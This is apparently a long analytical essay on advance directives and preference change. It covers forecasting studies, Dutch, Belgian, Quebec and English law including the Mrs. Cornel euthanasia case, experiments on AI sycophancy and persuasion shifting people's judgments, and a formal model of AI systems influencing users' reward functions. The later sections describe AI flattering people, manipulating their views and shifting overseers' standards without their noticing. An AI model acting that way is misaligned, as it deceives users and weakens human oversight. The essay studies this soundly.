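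These findings make one of Dworkin's conditions hard to check. He says a directive loses its authority if its author changes her mind while she still has capacity. But someone who changes her mind without noticing sees no reason to withdraw her directive. Because she never revoked it, her doctors may later assume she stood by it until she lost capacity, when she had stopped agreeing with it years earlier. Asking people to reread and confirm their directives every few years would help, because they could compare the text with what they now think.

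People also misremember their earlier values, which weakens a later self's testimony about them. Suppose a competent man says he never really meant his old refusal of treatment. He may be sincere and still be wrong, because people can easily mistake their present opinion for one they have always held. The engineer in the first section could make the same mistake about his old rule after a year of working with AI. A written record is better evidence of what someone used to think than his memory, but it can't show that the old opinion was right.

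### Predicting life with an illness

A steady preference can rest on a false prediction. In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance asked people to rate life with various health problems on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health. A rating of 0.5 means that someone would accept half as many years of life to live them in full health. Members of the public rated life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56.

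In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis, George Loewenstein and colleagues compared people's predictions about life on dialysis with patients' everyday moods. For a week, 49 dialysis patients and 49 similar healthy people recorded their moods on handheld computers when prompted. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, although healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy. When people imagine an illness, they tend to think more about the treatment and the losses than about the meals, conversations and television programs that still fill much of a patient's day. They also underestimate how far they will get used to the treatment and the losses.

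Adaptation has limits, however. Richard Lucas (2007) used German and British household surveys to follow people from before they became disabled until years afterward. Their life satisfaction dropped and mostly did not recover. Tracking the same people before and after is a better way to measure adaptation than comparing patients with healthy strangers. So although healthy people exaggerate the misery of illness, illness can still do substantial harm.

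People who have recovered from a condition are not necessarily better guides to what living with it is like. Dylan Smith, Peter Ubel and colleagues found in *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006) that people who used to have a colostomy, a surgical opening that diverts waste into a bag, rated life with one about as low as the general public did, while people who still had one rated it higher. This is a problem for Persad's suggestion that people who have recovered from reversible dementia could tell others what it was like, because they may remember it as worse than it was.

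The research on adaptation supports Dresser's claim that people misjudge conditions they have never lived with. But dialysis patients keep their memories and can compare their lives with what they had expected, whereas a patient with severe dementia may be content because she no longer knows what she has lost. Opponents of directives can say that her contentment is just as real, while defenders of directives can say that she hasn't adapted as a dialysis patient does, because she never came to terms with the loss.

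A wrong forecast most weakens the case for following a directive when someone refused treatment because she expected to be miserable. It matters much less if she refused because she believed that living without understanding is undignified, since she may have expected to be cheerful and refused anyway.

Research on forecasting can't refute that belief, but it gives people who hold it some reason for doubt. People's ideas of dignity may also change when they live with a condition, and a person's horror of dementia may depend more than she realizes on expecting to suffer. The simplest check is to ask her, while she is competent, whether she would still refuse treatment if she knew that she would be happy. Her doctors could then record her answer and her reasons.

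Experience can also improve these predictions. Most of the people with bipolar disorder who endorsed self-binding directives had past episodes to learn from. Nobody can experience severe Alzheimer's disease in advance, but Porteri (2018), in *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, recommends writing a directive soon after an early diagnosis. By then the patient knows which disease she has, her doctors can explain its usual course, and she is predicting a less distant future. Porteri thinks doctors should honor such directives, but accepts that the patient still can't take into account how she will feel when the disease is severe, because nobody knows enough about how such patients feel.

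### The end of history illusion

People may also underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. For example, thirty-year-olds expected to change less by forty than forty-year-olds said they had changed since thirty.

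In a smaller study by the same psychologists, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years. Others would pay only $80 on average to see the band that had been their favorite ten years earlier. People seemed willing to overpay for the chance to satisfy a taste they might not keep.

The main comparison relies on memory, and the forty-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality with a separate survey that had measured the same people about ten years apart. The actual changes were close to what people in their own study remembered and larger than what people predicted. The researchers had no similar check for values, which matter more to the dispute about directives.

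A statistical problem can also make people seem to underestimate how much they will change. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 5 out of 7, and in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 4, 5 or 6. If she has to give one number for her future rating, 5 is the best choice, and researchers will record that she expects no change. But people like her will change by an average of two-thirds of a point, up or down. She may know that she will probably change, and just not know in which direction.

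For someone writing a directive, being unsure which way her values will change matters as much as an illusion would. Either way, she has reason to review the document regularly and to consider how much freedom to give the people who will apply it. The study does not show that her later values will be wiser, and it covers changes that healthy adults can reflect on, not those that dementia brings.

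### How strictly people want others to follow their directives

Most arguments about advance directives assume that the people who sign them want them followed strictly. Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues tested this assumption in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992). They asked 150 competent dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway doctors and surrogates should have to override that choice if doing so would be in the patient's best interests.

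| Leeway to override | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

Always enforcing directives would go against the wishes of the 31% who gave others complete leeway, and always letting surrogates decide would go against the wishes of the 39% who gave none. This is a problem for anyone who bases the authority of directives on autonomy and wants to enforce them all equally strictly, because a patient who has the right to decide what happens to her in dementia also has the right to let someone else decide. The answers also resemble the third preference in Davis's account, which settles what others should do when two of a person's wishes conflict.

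But Sehgal and colleagues asked about overriding a directive for the patient's good, not about a contented patient who asks for treatment. Someone might trust her daughter to make an exception and still not want her own later requests to count. The patients had also experienced dialysis themselves, and healthy people might answer differently about treatments they have never had.

People seem willing to grant leeway even after thinking about it. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (2013) reports an experiment in which some participants discussed the ethics of surrogate consent to dementia research. In several of the research scenarios, they became more willing than a control group to let surrogates depart from their stated wishes. A month later, 71% would allow it even for a risky gene transfer study. Letting a relative decide about research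 is a smaller step than letting her decide whether one lives, so the figure may not apply to directives like Margo's.

Some directives now state how much leeway others have in following them. One version of the Dartmouth Dementia Directive, which *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* places at the permissive extreme, offers guidance without limiting the authority of the patient's chosen representative. Such statements save doctors from guessing whether the patient meant the directive to be binding.

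Giving surrogates leeway transfers the decision to people who also make mistakes. Shalowitz and colleagues describe an analysis of 16 studies in which surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices in hypothetical situations about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. A person who wants her competent preferences followed as accurately as possible should therefore write them down and give little leeway. She might have a different reason to give leeway if she wants her surrogate to respond to how she is at the time, and these studies don't test how well surrogates do that. For example, Margo's daughter might ask for antibiotics because her mother enjoys her days, without trying to predict what Margo would have said at fifty.

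## How the law settles conflicts between directives and later wishes

Lawmakers in the Netherlands, Quebec, and England and Wales have made rules for patients who requested death or refused treatment in advance and later seem to want to live, and Belgium is drafting some. None of these rules fully follows Dworkin or Dresser. This section starts with the Dutch rules because a doctor went on trial over them.

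### The case of Mrs. Cornel

In the Netherlands, a doctor who ends a patient's life at the patient's request commits a crime punishable by up to twelve years in prison, unless she meets the six requirements of a law that took effect in 2002. The two most relevant here are that the patient has made a voluntary and well-considered request and is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Anyone aged sixteen or over can write the request in advance, and a doctor may accept the document in place of a spoken request once the patient can no longer express their will.

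Wijsbek describes the case in detail and calls the patient Mrs. Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia before dying, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. When doctors diagnosed her with the disease in 2012, she signed a printed euthanasia request and added a handwritten clause about dementia. She wanted euthanasia while she was "still passably conscious" and could no longer live at home with her husband, and she definitely did not want to go into an institution.

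In January 2015 she updated the clause and asked for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". The Royal Dutch Medical Association still required patients to confirm their wish before a doctor acted on it, and her geriatrician had told her so, which may explain the new wording. But the clause could now mean either that she wanted to die once she had to enter a nursing home or that she wanted to die only when she herself asked.

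She entered a nursing home in March 2016, aged 74. She cried a lot, fought with other residents and roamed the corridors at night looking for her husband. About twenty times a day she told the staff she wanted to die. Yet Marinou Arends, the geriatrician who treated her, asked three times whether to help her die, and the woman never said yes. Once she looked bewildered and answered that this would be going too far. At other moments she said she did not want to die yet, according to a letter from ministers to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, 2020).

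Two independent doctors, the family and the care team agreed with Arends that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably and that her directive applied. One morning in April, Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, to keep her from panicking or resisting. Forty-five minutes later Mrs. Cornel was still half awake, so Arends injected a second dose. As Arends gave her the drug that induces coma, Mrs. Cornel half rose. Her family laid her back and held her, and Arends injected the rest.

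### How the committees and courts ruled

The regional committees that review every reported case of euthanasia, known as the RTE, found that Arends had not met the legal requirements. They thought the directive had two possible meanings, and that Arends should have taken the more cautious course because Mrs. Cornel could no longer clarify which one she meant. The medical disciplinary court also found the wording too unclear and gave Arends a warning, its lightest penalty.

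In September 2019 the criminal court in The Hague acquitted the doctor. The judges read the directive together with what Mrs. Cornel had told her family doctor, her geriatrician, her husband and her daughter. They also argued that if she had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself, her directive would have done nothing but announce a later request. That is a good reason to interpret most directives as having an effect. It is weaker here, because her geriatrician had told her that she would have to confirm her wish, and she might well have written the directive for that purpose.

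The courts also disagreed about whether Arends should have told Mrs. Cornel about the planned euthanasia. The disciplinary court held that a doctor must at least try to discuss the plan, even with a patient who lacks all capacity. The criminal court found no such duty in the law and saw no value in asking someone to confirm a wish she could no longer form. Wijsbek agrees with the criminal court, pointing out that Mrs. Cornel didn't recognize herself in the mirror and so could hardly apply the idea of euthanasia to herself.

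But the same woman said twenty times a day that she wanted to die, and people took those remarks seriously. According to Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, the disciplinary court even suggested that a consistent wish to die could have made up for the unclear directive, despite her incapacity. It would be fairer to treat all her remarks as evidence of how she felt and not as decisions. They would then show great distress, and some reluctance or fear when Arends brought up helping her die.

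The RTE objected to the hidden sedative and thought Arends should have stopped when Mrs. Cornel moved. The disciplinary court accepted that doctors may sedate a patient beforehand to prevent agitation, and that the movement could have been a startle reaction. An anesthetist later supported Arends's view that it was a reflex. A flinch during an injection reveals little about whether someone wants to live. The sedative is harder to defend, because a drug given to prevent resistance also prevents a patient from objecting. Doctors can reduce the problem by watching for objections in the weeks beforehand, as Arends did, but that doesn't explain why she had to give the drug secretly. Before the trial, 220 Dutch doctors had declared in newspaper advertisements that they would never perform euthanasia on someone who was unaware of it.

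The prosecutors did not appeal, but the procurator general took both judgments to the Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) "in the interest of the law", a procedure that clarifies the rules without affecting the doctor. In April 2020 the court upheld the criminal court's judgment and set aside the disciplinary one. *Summary, conclusion* (Hoge Raad, 2020), the court's English summary, confirms that doctors may interpret a directive in light of the circumstances as well as its wording. They may also sedate a patient before euthanasia if she might behave irrationally or unpredictably. However, her behavior or remarks can still prevent euthanasia if they show that her condition isn't the one her directive describes.

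### What Dutch doctors may do now

The committees apply these rulings through the RTE's *Euthanasiecode* (2026), in force since January. A doctor who wants to act on a directive in advanced dementia must take these steps:

1. He satisfies himself that the patient wrote the directive voluntarily, after careful thought and with capacity.
2. He checks that it requests euthanasia for a time when she can no longer express her will. If no physical illness is making her suffer unbearably, she must also have written that she would find her mental suffering in that state unbearable, and that this is why she is asking.
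3. He establishes that she is now in the state she described, and looks for anything she says or does that counts against going ahead.
4. He satisfies himself that she is suffering unbearably at present. Reaching the state in the directive is not enough, so he must be able to infer her suffering from a physical condition or from her consistent behavior.

The doctor must also try to communicate with the patient about his plan, but he need not ask whether she wants to live or die. The Supreme Court saw reason for him to consult two independent doctors instead of the usual one.

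The effect of an objection depends on when the patient makes it. If she still has capacity to decide about euthanasia, the doctor can treat it as withdrawing or changing her request, and he may not go ahead. Once she loses that capacity, she can no longer withdraw the request. But clear remarks or consistent behavior that conflict with it can show that the situation she foresaw has not arisen, or that she isn't suffering unbearably.

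These rules keep Dworkin's condition that only a competent change of mind cancels a decision, but they often produce the result Dresser wants. Suppose a woman asked in advance for euthanasia when she no longer recognized her children. She now doesn't recognize them, but she is cheerful and looks forward to her walks. She hasn't revoked her request, and she may have foreseen that she would be content. A Dutch doctor still cannot legally end her life, because she isn't suffering.

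Asscher and van de Vathorst conclude that under Dutch law the patient's earlier and current interests must both support euthanasia. They would prefer to follow the directive even when the patient doesn't seem to suffer. They argue that observers can only guess at her present interests, whereas she should have considered the possibility of being happy with dementia when she wrote the directive. But if doctors can't tell whether a smiling patient is doing well, their uncertainty is also a reason against euthanasia, because it is irreversible.

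A Dutch euthanasia directive works as a permission that only the earlier self can give. It is more than evidence of the patient's wishes, because it supplies the request without which a doctor who performed euthanasia would commit a crime. But it does not bind the doctor, who may refuse to act on it even if the patient meets every requirement.

Doctors rarely use this permission. The RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the committees' annual report, counts 10,341 cases of euthanasia reported in 2025, including 499 based on dementia. In 492 of these the patient still had capacity, and the other seven relied on a directive in advanced dementia. The committees assessed eleven such cases that year, including four that had arrived in 2024. There were two in 2019, and members of the Dutch parliament cited a provisional figure of six for 2024.

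One case assessed in 2025 involved a woman in her sixties with early-onset Alzheimer's. She wandered the corridors crying out in despair, and several kinds of medication failed to calm her. The doctor visited her six times in two months and found nothing in her words or behavior that counted against euthanasia. Her case was therefore very different from Margo's, and clearer than Mrs. Cornel's.

### Belgium's draft

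Belgium currently requires a patient to have capacity when she requests euthanasia, the broadcaster BRF reports in *CD&V will Euthanasie-Gesetz für Demenzkranke ändern*. Belgians can sign advance declarations, but these apply only if the patient is irreversibly unconscious. Six of the 4,486 euthanasia cases in 2025 relied on one, according to the Federale Controle- en Evaluatiecommissie Euthanasie's *Cijfers euthanasie 2025*.

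People with dementia therefore have to act while they still can. The De Standaard article *Ook met gevorderde dementie moet euthanasie mogelijk zijn* (2025) reports that 56 did so in 2024, and that people generally feel such patients die too early. Pope and colleagues describe similar cases. Another De Standaard article, *In het debat over euthanasie bij dementie zijn morele complexiteit, professionele zorgvuldigheid* (2026), reports that 39,706 people signed a petition to extend the law after the death of Lode Deconinck, who had young-onset dementia and had wanted to live longer.

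In the summer of 2026, Belgium's justice minister, Annelies Verlinden, a Christian Democrat, drafted a law that would let people request euthanasia in advance. At the end of September, The Brussels Times reported that the health minister, Frank Vandenbroucke, a socialist, would examine its medical side. A person could, for example, ask in advance to receive euthanasia once she no longer recognizes her children. She would also have to follow a care plan drawn up with doctors and people she trusts, and they would have to consider palliative care.

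Under the proposal, if she later says she doesn't want euthanasia or shows signs of resisting it, doctors would not perform it on the basis of her declaration. This would apply even if she had reached the stage she described and her relatives were sure she had wanted to die. Doctors and other specialists would have to discuss the case again.

Among the governing parties, Vooruit wants people who sign a declaration to be confident that others will respect it, while CD&V insists that a patient's later behavior and wishes must count too. Vooruit's concern bears on the purpose of the reform, because someone who fears that pushing a doctor's arm away will cancel her declaration may still choose to die early. But doctors would have to carry out a stricter rule, and the geriatrician Nele Van Den Noortgate cites surveys in which 80% of doctors would not want to perform euthanasia on a patient who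 appeared to refuse.

A separate Belgian bill would come much closer to Dworkin's view. De Standaard's opinion article *Wie de euthanasie-arts elke beoordeling van het lijden ontneemt* (2026) criticizes the bill because the patient would define unbearable suffering in advance, and the doctor would only check whether she had reached the state she described. A contented patient could then receive euthanasia, which Dutch law rules out.

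### Quebec, and refusals in England and Wales

Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical aid in dying since 30 October 2024. A person whose serious and incurable illness will take away her capacity can describe, with a professional's help, the symptoms at which she wants to die. Once she has lost capacity, she must show those symptoms repeatedly, and a professional must conclude that she is suffering unbearably. If she then expresses a refusal, the staff must respect it, even though she can no longer formally withdraw her request. Unlike Dutch doctors, they don't have to work out what the refusal implies about her suffering.

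This makes it important to separate refusals from reflexes. Canada's federal Criminal Code does so in a related situation, where a patient has agreed in advance to receive aid in dying on a set date even if she loses capacity first. The procedure must stop if she refuses or resists, but involuntary words, sounds or gestures in response to contact don't count as refusal or resistance. Under a similar rule, Mrs. Cornel's movement would probably not have counted as a refusal if it was a reflex, but the rule would not have excluded her earlier answer that euthanasia would be going too far.

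In England and Wales, an advance refusal becomes invalid if the person who made it later does anything "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their fixed decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person needs capacity to withdraw a refusal formally, but the Act doesn't expressly require capacity for inconsistent conduct. Read literally, it might allow a doctor to decide that the woman with pneumonia in the first section undid her refusal by readily taking the antibiotics. Pope and colleagues would object that taking a tablet doesn't show a change of mind. The phrase "fixed decision" gives their objection some support, since she may no longer be able to form or give up such a decision.

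English law also favors treatment when doctors are unsure. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust*, two years before the Act, the judge put the burden of proof on those who rely on a refusal and held that any doubt should count in favor of preserving life. Under the Act, doctors aren't liable for treating a patient unless they are satisfied that a valid refusal covers the treatment.

### How the rules compare

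| Rules | Purpose of the directive | Is the directive enough? | Objection made without capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Ending life | No, the patient must also be suffering unbearably | Can block euthanasia as evidence about her condition |
| Belgium (Verlinden's draft) | Ending life | No, she also needs a care plan | Stops doctors from relying on the declaration alone |
| Quebec | Ending life | No, she must also be suffering unbearably | Stops the procedure |
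| England and Wales | Refusing treatment | Yes, if valid and applicable | May invalidate the refusal if clearly inconsistent with it |

A directive has more force when it refuses treatment than when it asks a doctor to end life. Gloeckler and Scholten found that advance refusals of nonpsychiatric treatment are binding in Switzerland, the Netherlands and Germany, even if they may shorten the patient's life. So a Dutch directive refusing antibiotics would ordinarily prevent doctors from treating Margo's pneumonia, but one requesting euthanasia would fail because she is happy, even though following either would lead to her death.

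Gloeckler and Scholten explain that Dutch courts first allowed euthanasia because doctors can face a conflict between preserving life and relieving suffering. If the patient isn't suffering, that conflict doesn't arise. A refusal of treatment needs no such justification, because the patient is only asking doctors to leave her alone. This account of what doctors may do explains why the law treats euthanasia and refusal of treatment differently, but it doesn't show that Margo's happiness matters less when she has pneumonia.

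The rules also set a lower standard for objecting to euthanasia than for requesting it. A patient without capacity can often prevent it by what she says or does, but can't obtain it that way. Without her directive, Mrs. Cornel could not lawfully have received euthanasia, however often she said she wanted to die.

The best argument for this asymmetry is that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Let *p* be the probability that an objection reflects a real interest in living, *L* the harm of wrongly ending a life, and *S* the harm of wrongly letting suffering continue. Stopping does less expected harm if

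$$p>\frac{S}{L+S}$$

If wrongly ending a life is nine times as bad as wrongly prolonging it, doctors should stop whenever *p* is above 10%. They do not need to believe that the patient is competent to object, or even that her objection is probably sincere. They can also reconsider next month, so stopping may prolong her suffering by a month rather than for the rest of her life.

In this argument, the objection counts as evidence, so the later self doesn't need to have authority. But someone must still decide how bad each mistake is. A woman who signed a directive because she considered life with severe dementia worse than death would give *L* a much lower value, and rules that require stopping at any sign of resistance override that judgment.

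These rules also don't favor the later self in general. Dutch law on self-binding directives lets a person's earlier request for treatment override their later refusal. When a patient in England who lacks capacity pulls out a drip that is keeping her alive, her doctors may put it back if they judge that to be in her best interests, even if she never signed anything.

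## What contact with AI does to people's judgments

Illness changed what most of the patients in earlier sections wanted. Overseers might change because of the work itself, like the engineer who now routinely approves actions he once forbade. Experiments show that contact with AI can shift people's judgments, for better and for worse. But the contact was usually brief, and few experiments tested anything as settled as a person's values.

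### How much people change without AI

People often change their answers without any contact with AI. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included the same six cases in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answers to the repeated cases about 6% to 20% of the time. They did so most often on cases they found difficult.

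Random changes largely cancel out over many cases, whereas a biased AI would push most people the same way. But people's judgments can also change systematically without AI. When Keswani and colleagues modeled how each person made decisions in each session, the models agreed less as time passed. Some people seemed to simplify their approach, such as by considering fewer facts about the patients. So even if an overseer's verdicts drift steadily, researchers can't tell whether the AI caused it without a comparison group that makes the same judgments without the AI.

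### Picking up a system's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder on average, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

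The system exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose the answers had nothing to do with the faces, but 53% of them were "more sad". A system that always answers "more sad" would match 53% of them, while one that gives that answer at random 53% of the time would match only about 50%. When Glickman and Sharot trained the system on random answers with this slight bias, it answered "more sad" for every group. AI trained on overseers' inconsistent verdicts could exaggerate the overseers' biases in the same way.

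Another 50 people then did the task with the biased system. On each of 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the system's answer, and could change their own. Before working with the system, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, this rose to an average of 56.3%, and to 61% in the last block of trials. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the system's answer for the same faces, so they were not just copying it.

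A comparison group that worked with human partners showed no such shift, partly because the human partners were less biased than the system. What people believed about their partner also mattered. When a human partner disagreed with them, people changed their answer 11% of the time if they knew the partner was human, and 32% if they thought it was an AI.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. After they worked with an accurate AI algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm raised their estimates by about two points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equally strong effects from both. If people who oversee AI also misjudge its influence on them, their assurances that a system hasn't biased them are weak evidence.

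Glickman and Sharot also showed people pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which depicted white men. Afterwards, people chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The choices of a comparison group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. Each of these experiments took place in a single session, and the researchers didn't test whether the effects lasted.

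### Flattery

Chatbots often agree with users or praise them when they shouldn't, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 Reddit posts by people who, according to other Reddit users, had behaved badly. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

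The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI over eight rounds of chat. Immediately afterwards, people who had used the flattering AI rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, or about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship, a difference of about half a point. The experiment had no comparison group without AI, and the non-flattering AI brought up the other person's perspective more often, so part of these differences may come from the non-flattering AI making people more critical of themselves.

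A later experiment gives some support to this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, the flattering AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Both results can be correct, because blaming someone else isn't the same as feeling in the right. But flattery may do less harm than the 25% figure suggests.

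Flattery also affects how people rate AI, which matters for oversight because developers train AI on such ratings. In both experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the flattering AI more. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. Training on ratings like these would reward flattery even if nobody's values changed. However, these people were discussing their own lives, and an overseer comparing two answers to a stranger's question has less reason to enjoy the flattery.

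### Persuasion

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on moral judgments. Fifty-three young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one example, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. The participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. For another four, they had a neutral conversation with a different chatbot.

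When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were later 4.7. Average ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. Teng and colleagues claim that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those immediately after the chat, so the results are better evidence that the effect lasted than that it grew.

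The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move there anyway when people answer again. The neutral conversations don't fully rule out this explanation, because their average combined high and low ratings, which could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded it, but such a small study needs repeating. People can also judge one act less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before.

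*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, since revised) covers far more people, though it concerns political opinions and donations rather than moral values. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 6,923 people to talk with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The political conversations were about British policies and typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale relative to the comparison group, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

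AI seems to have won by giving people more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. With those limits, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

In a follow-up that was not part of the original study design, 2,782 people answered the political questions again after five to ten months. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

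Overseers talk to AI constantly, so it matters whether such effects add up. Ten conversations that each left a lasting shift of 1.9 points would produce a total shift of 19 points if the shifts accumulated, but the lasting change might stay near two points if each conversation only renewed the previous shift. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research.

Persuasion by AI can also correct mistakes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot based on GPT-4 discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the study, which included a follow-up at two months, as evidence that AI can lead people to reject such beliefs. This looks like learning, because people gave up beliefs that conflict with independent evidence.

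But Costello and colleagues reported in a 2026 preprint that AI can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. So someone whose mind was changed by a chatbot hasn't necessarily learned something. That depends on whether the chatbot's claims are true, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that audiences can't be relied on to check them.

### Studies lasting days or weeks

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots used personal information from a survey or from earlier chats, while the comparison chatbot used neither. How competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. Because everyone used an AI, the study can't separate the effects of using it from those of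 answering similar questions every day.

In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI conversations. People in the neutral group preferred to seek advice from friends and family rather than AI. This preference was 0.37 points weaker in the flattering group, on a seven-point scale. People in the flattering group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70.

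Both differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider small. The flattering AI had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, which is people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong. If it had made people more sure of themselves in general, their intellectual humility would probably have fallen.

For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers asked some to talk about personal matters, others about impersonal ones, and the rest about anything they liked. People became more inclined to discuss personal issues with AI and less inclined to do so with humans, but only when their conversations turned personal. Again, all the groups compared used AI.

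An overseer who starts asking an AI about difficult cases instead of asking colleagues would have fewer chances to hear that his standards had drifted. This could matter even if he only prefers talking to the AI and hasn't adopted its values.

### From the public to trained overseers

Most of these studies used members of the public or students, and none followed trained overseers at work. The amount of contact and the time of the last check also varied widely:

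| Study | Contact with AI | Last check |
|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot | One session | Same session |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | One chat of eight rounds | Immediately afterwards |
| Teng and colleagues | Brief chats about eight acts | 14–16 days later |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political opinions | Typically 14 minutes per chat | 5–10 months later |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 15–20 minutes a day for five days | Fifth day |
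| Ibrahim and colleagues, main trial | 12 chats over three weeks | End of the three weeks |
| Shi and colleagues, 28-day study | Five minutes a day for 28 days | End of the study |

The studies that lasted weeks mainly measured how people felt about AI and whom they wanted to talk to, while the studies of moral and political judgment used brief conversations. An engineer who works with an AI for four hours a day, 220 days a year, spends 880 hours with it. Someone who completed every conversation in the 28-day study spent less than two and a half hours. The engineer's judgments might drift further with each month of contact, or they might soon settle or return to where they started.

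Overseers also differ from the people in these experiments. They may follow written standards, and they know their job includes catching the system's mistakes, which should make them harder to influence. But they see far more of the system's work, and training may adapt the system to whatever wins their approval. The experiments make it plausible that AI could influence overseers without their noticing, but the claim that long contact changes their deeper values is an extrapolation.

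Researchers could test this more directly by recording overseers' verdicts on a set of cases before they start work, then mixing those cases into their work over a year without telling them which ones. They would need to compare these overseers with equally experienced reviewers who check work done by people, since a year of reviewing can change anyone's standards. Some cases should have answers that experts can verify independently, so the researchers can see whether the overseers have become more accurate or only more like the AI.

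## Formal models of whose preferences an AI should serve

An AI system trained to please people can succeed by giving them what they want or by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food. Her first instruction is a simple Ulysses contract, with the assistant in the position of Ulysses's crew.

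Suppose developers trained the assistant to make Alice as satisfied as possible in the end. It may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice keeps eating badly and is sincerely content. Her later self approves of what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

### A person whose scores can change

Engineers often describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process. It consists of the situations the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total score over a number of steps called the horizon. The scores represent what the person wants, and the reward function never changes.

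Carroll and colleagues use a separate reward function for each state of mind the person could be in. The system's actions can change that state of mind as well as the world. A state of mind includes anything that affects how the person would score a step, so it can change when the person's beliefs or mood change, even if their values don't.

Let θ stand for a state of mind, and let *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) be the score that someone in that state of mind gives to action *a* when it takes the world from situation *s* to situation *s*′. Over a horizon of *H* steps, the total is

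$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Unlike an ordinary Markov decision process, which has only one θ, this model requires someone to decide which θ to use for each step. That θ need not be the person's state of mind at the time. For example, a sober man can have firm views about what his friends should do when he is drunk.

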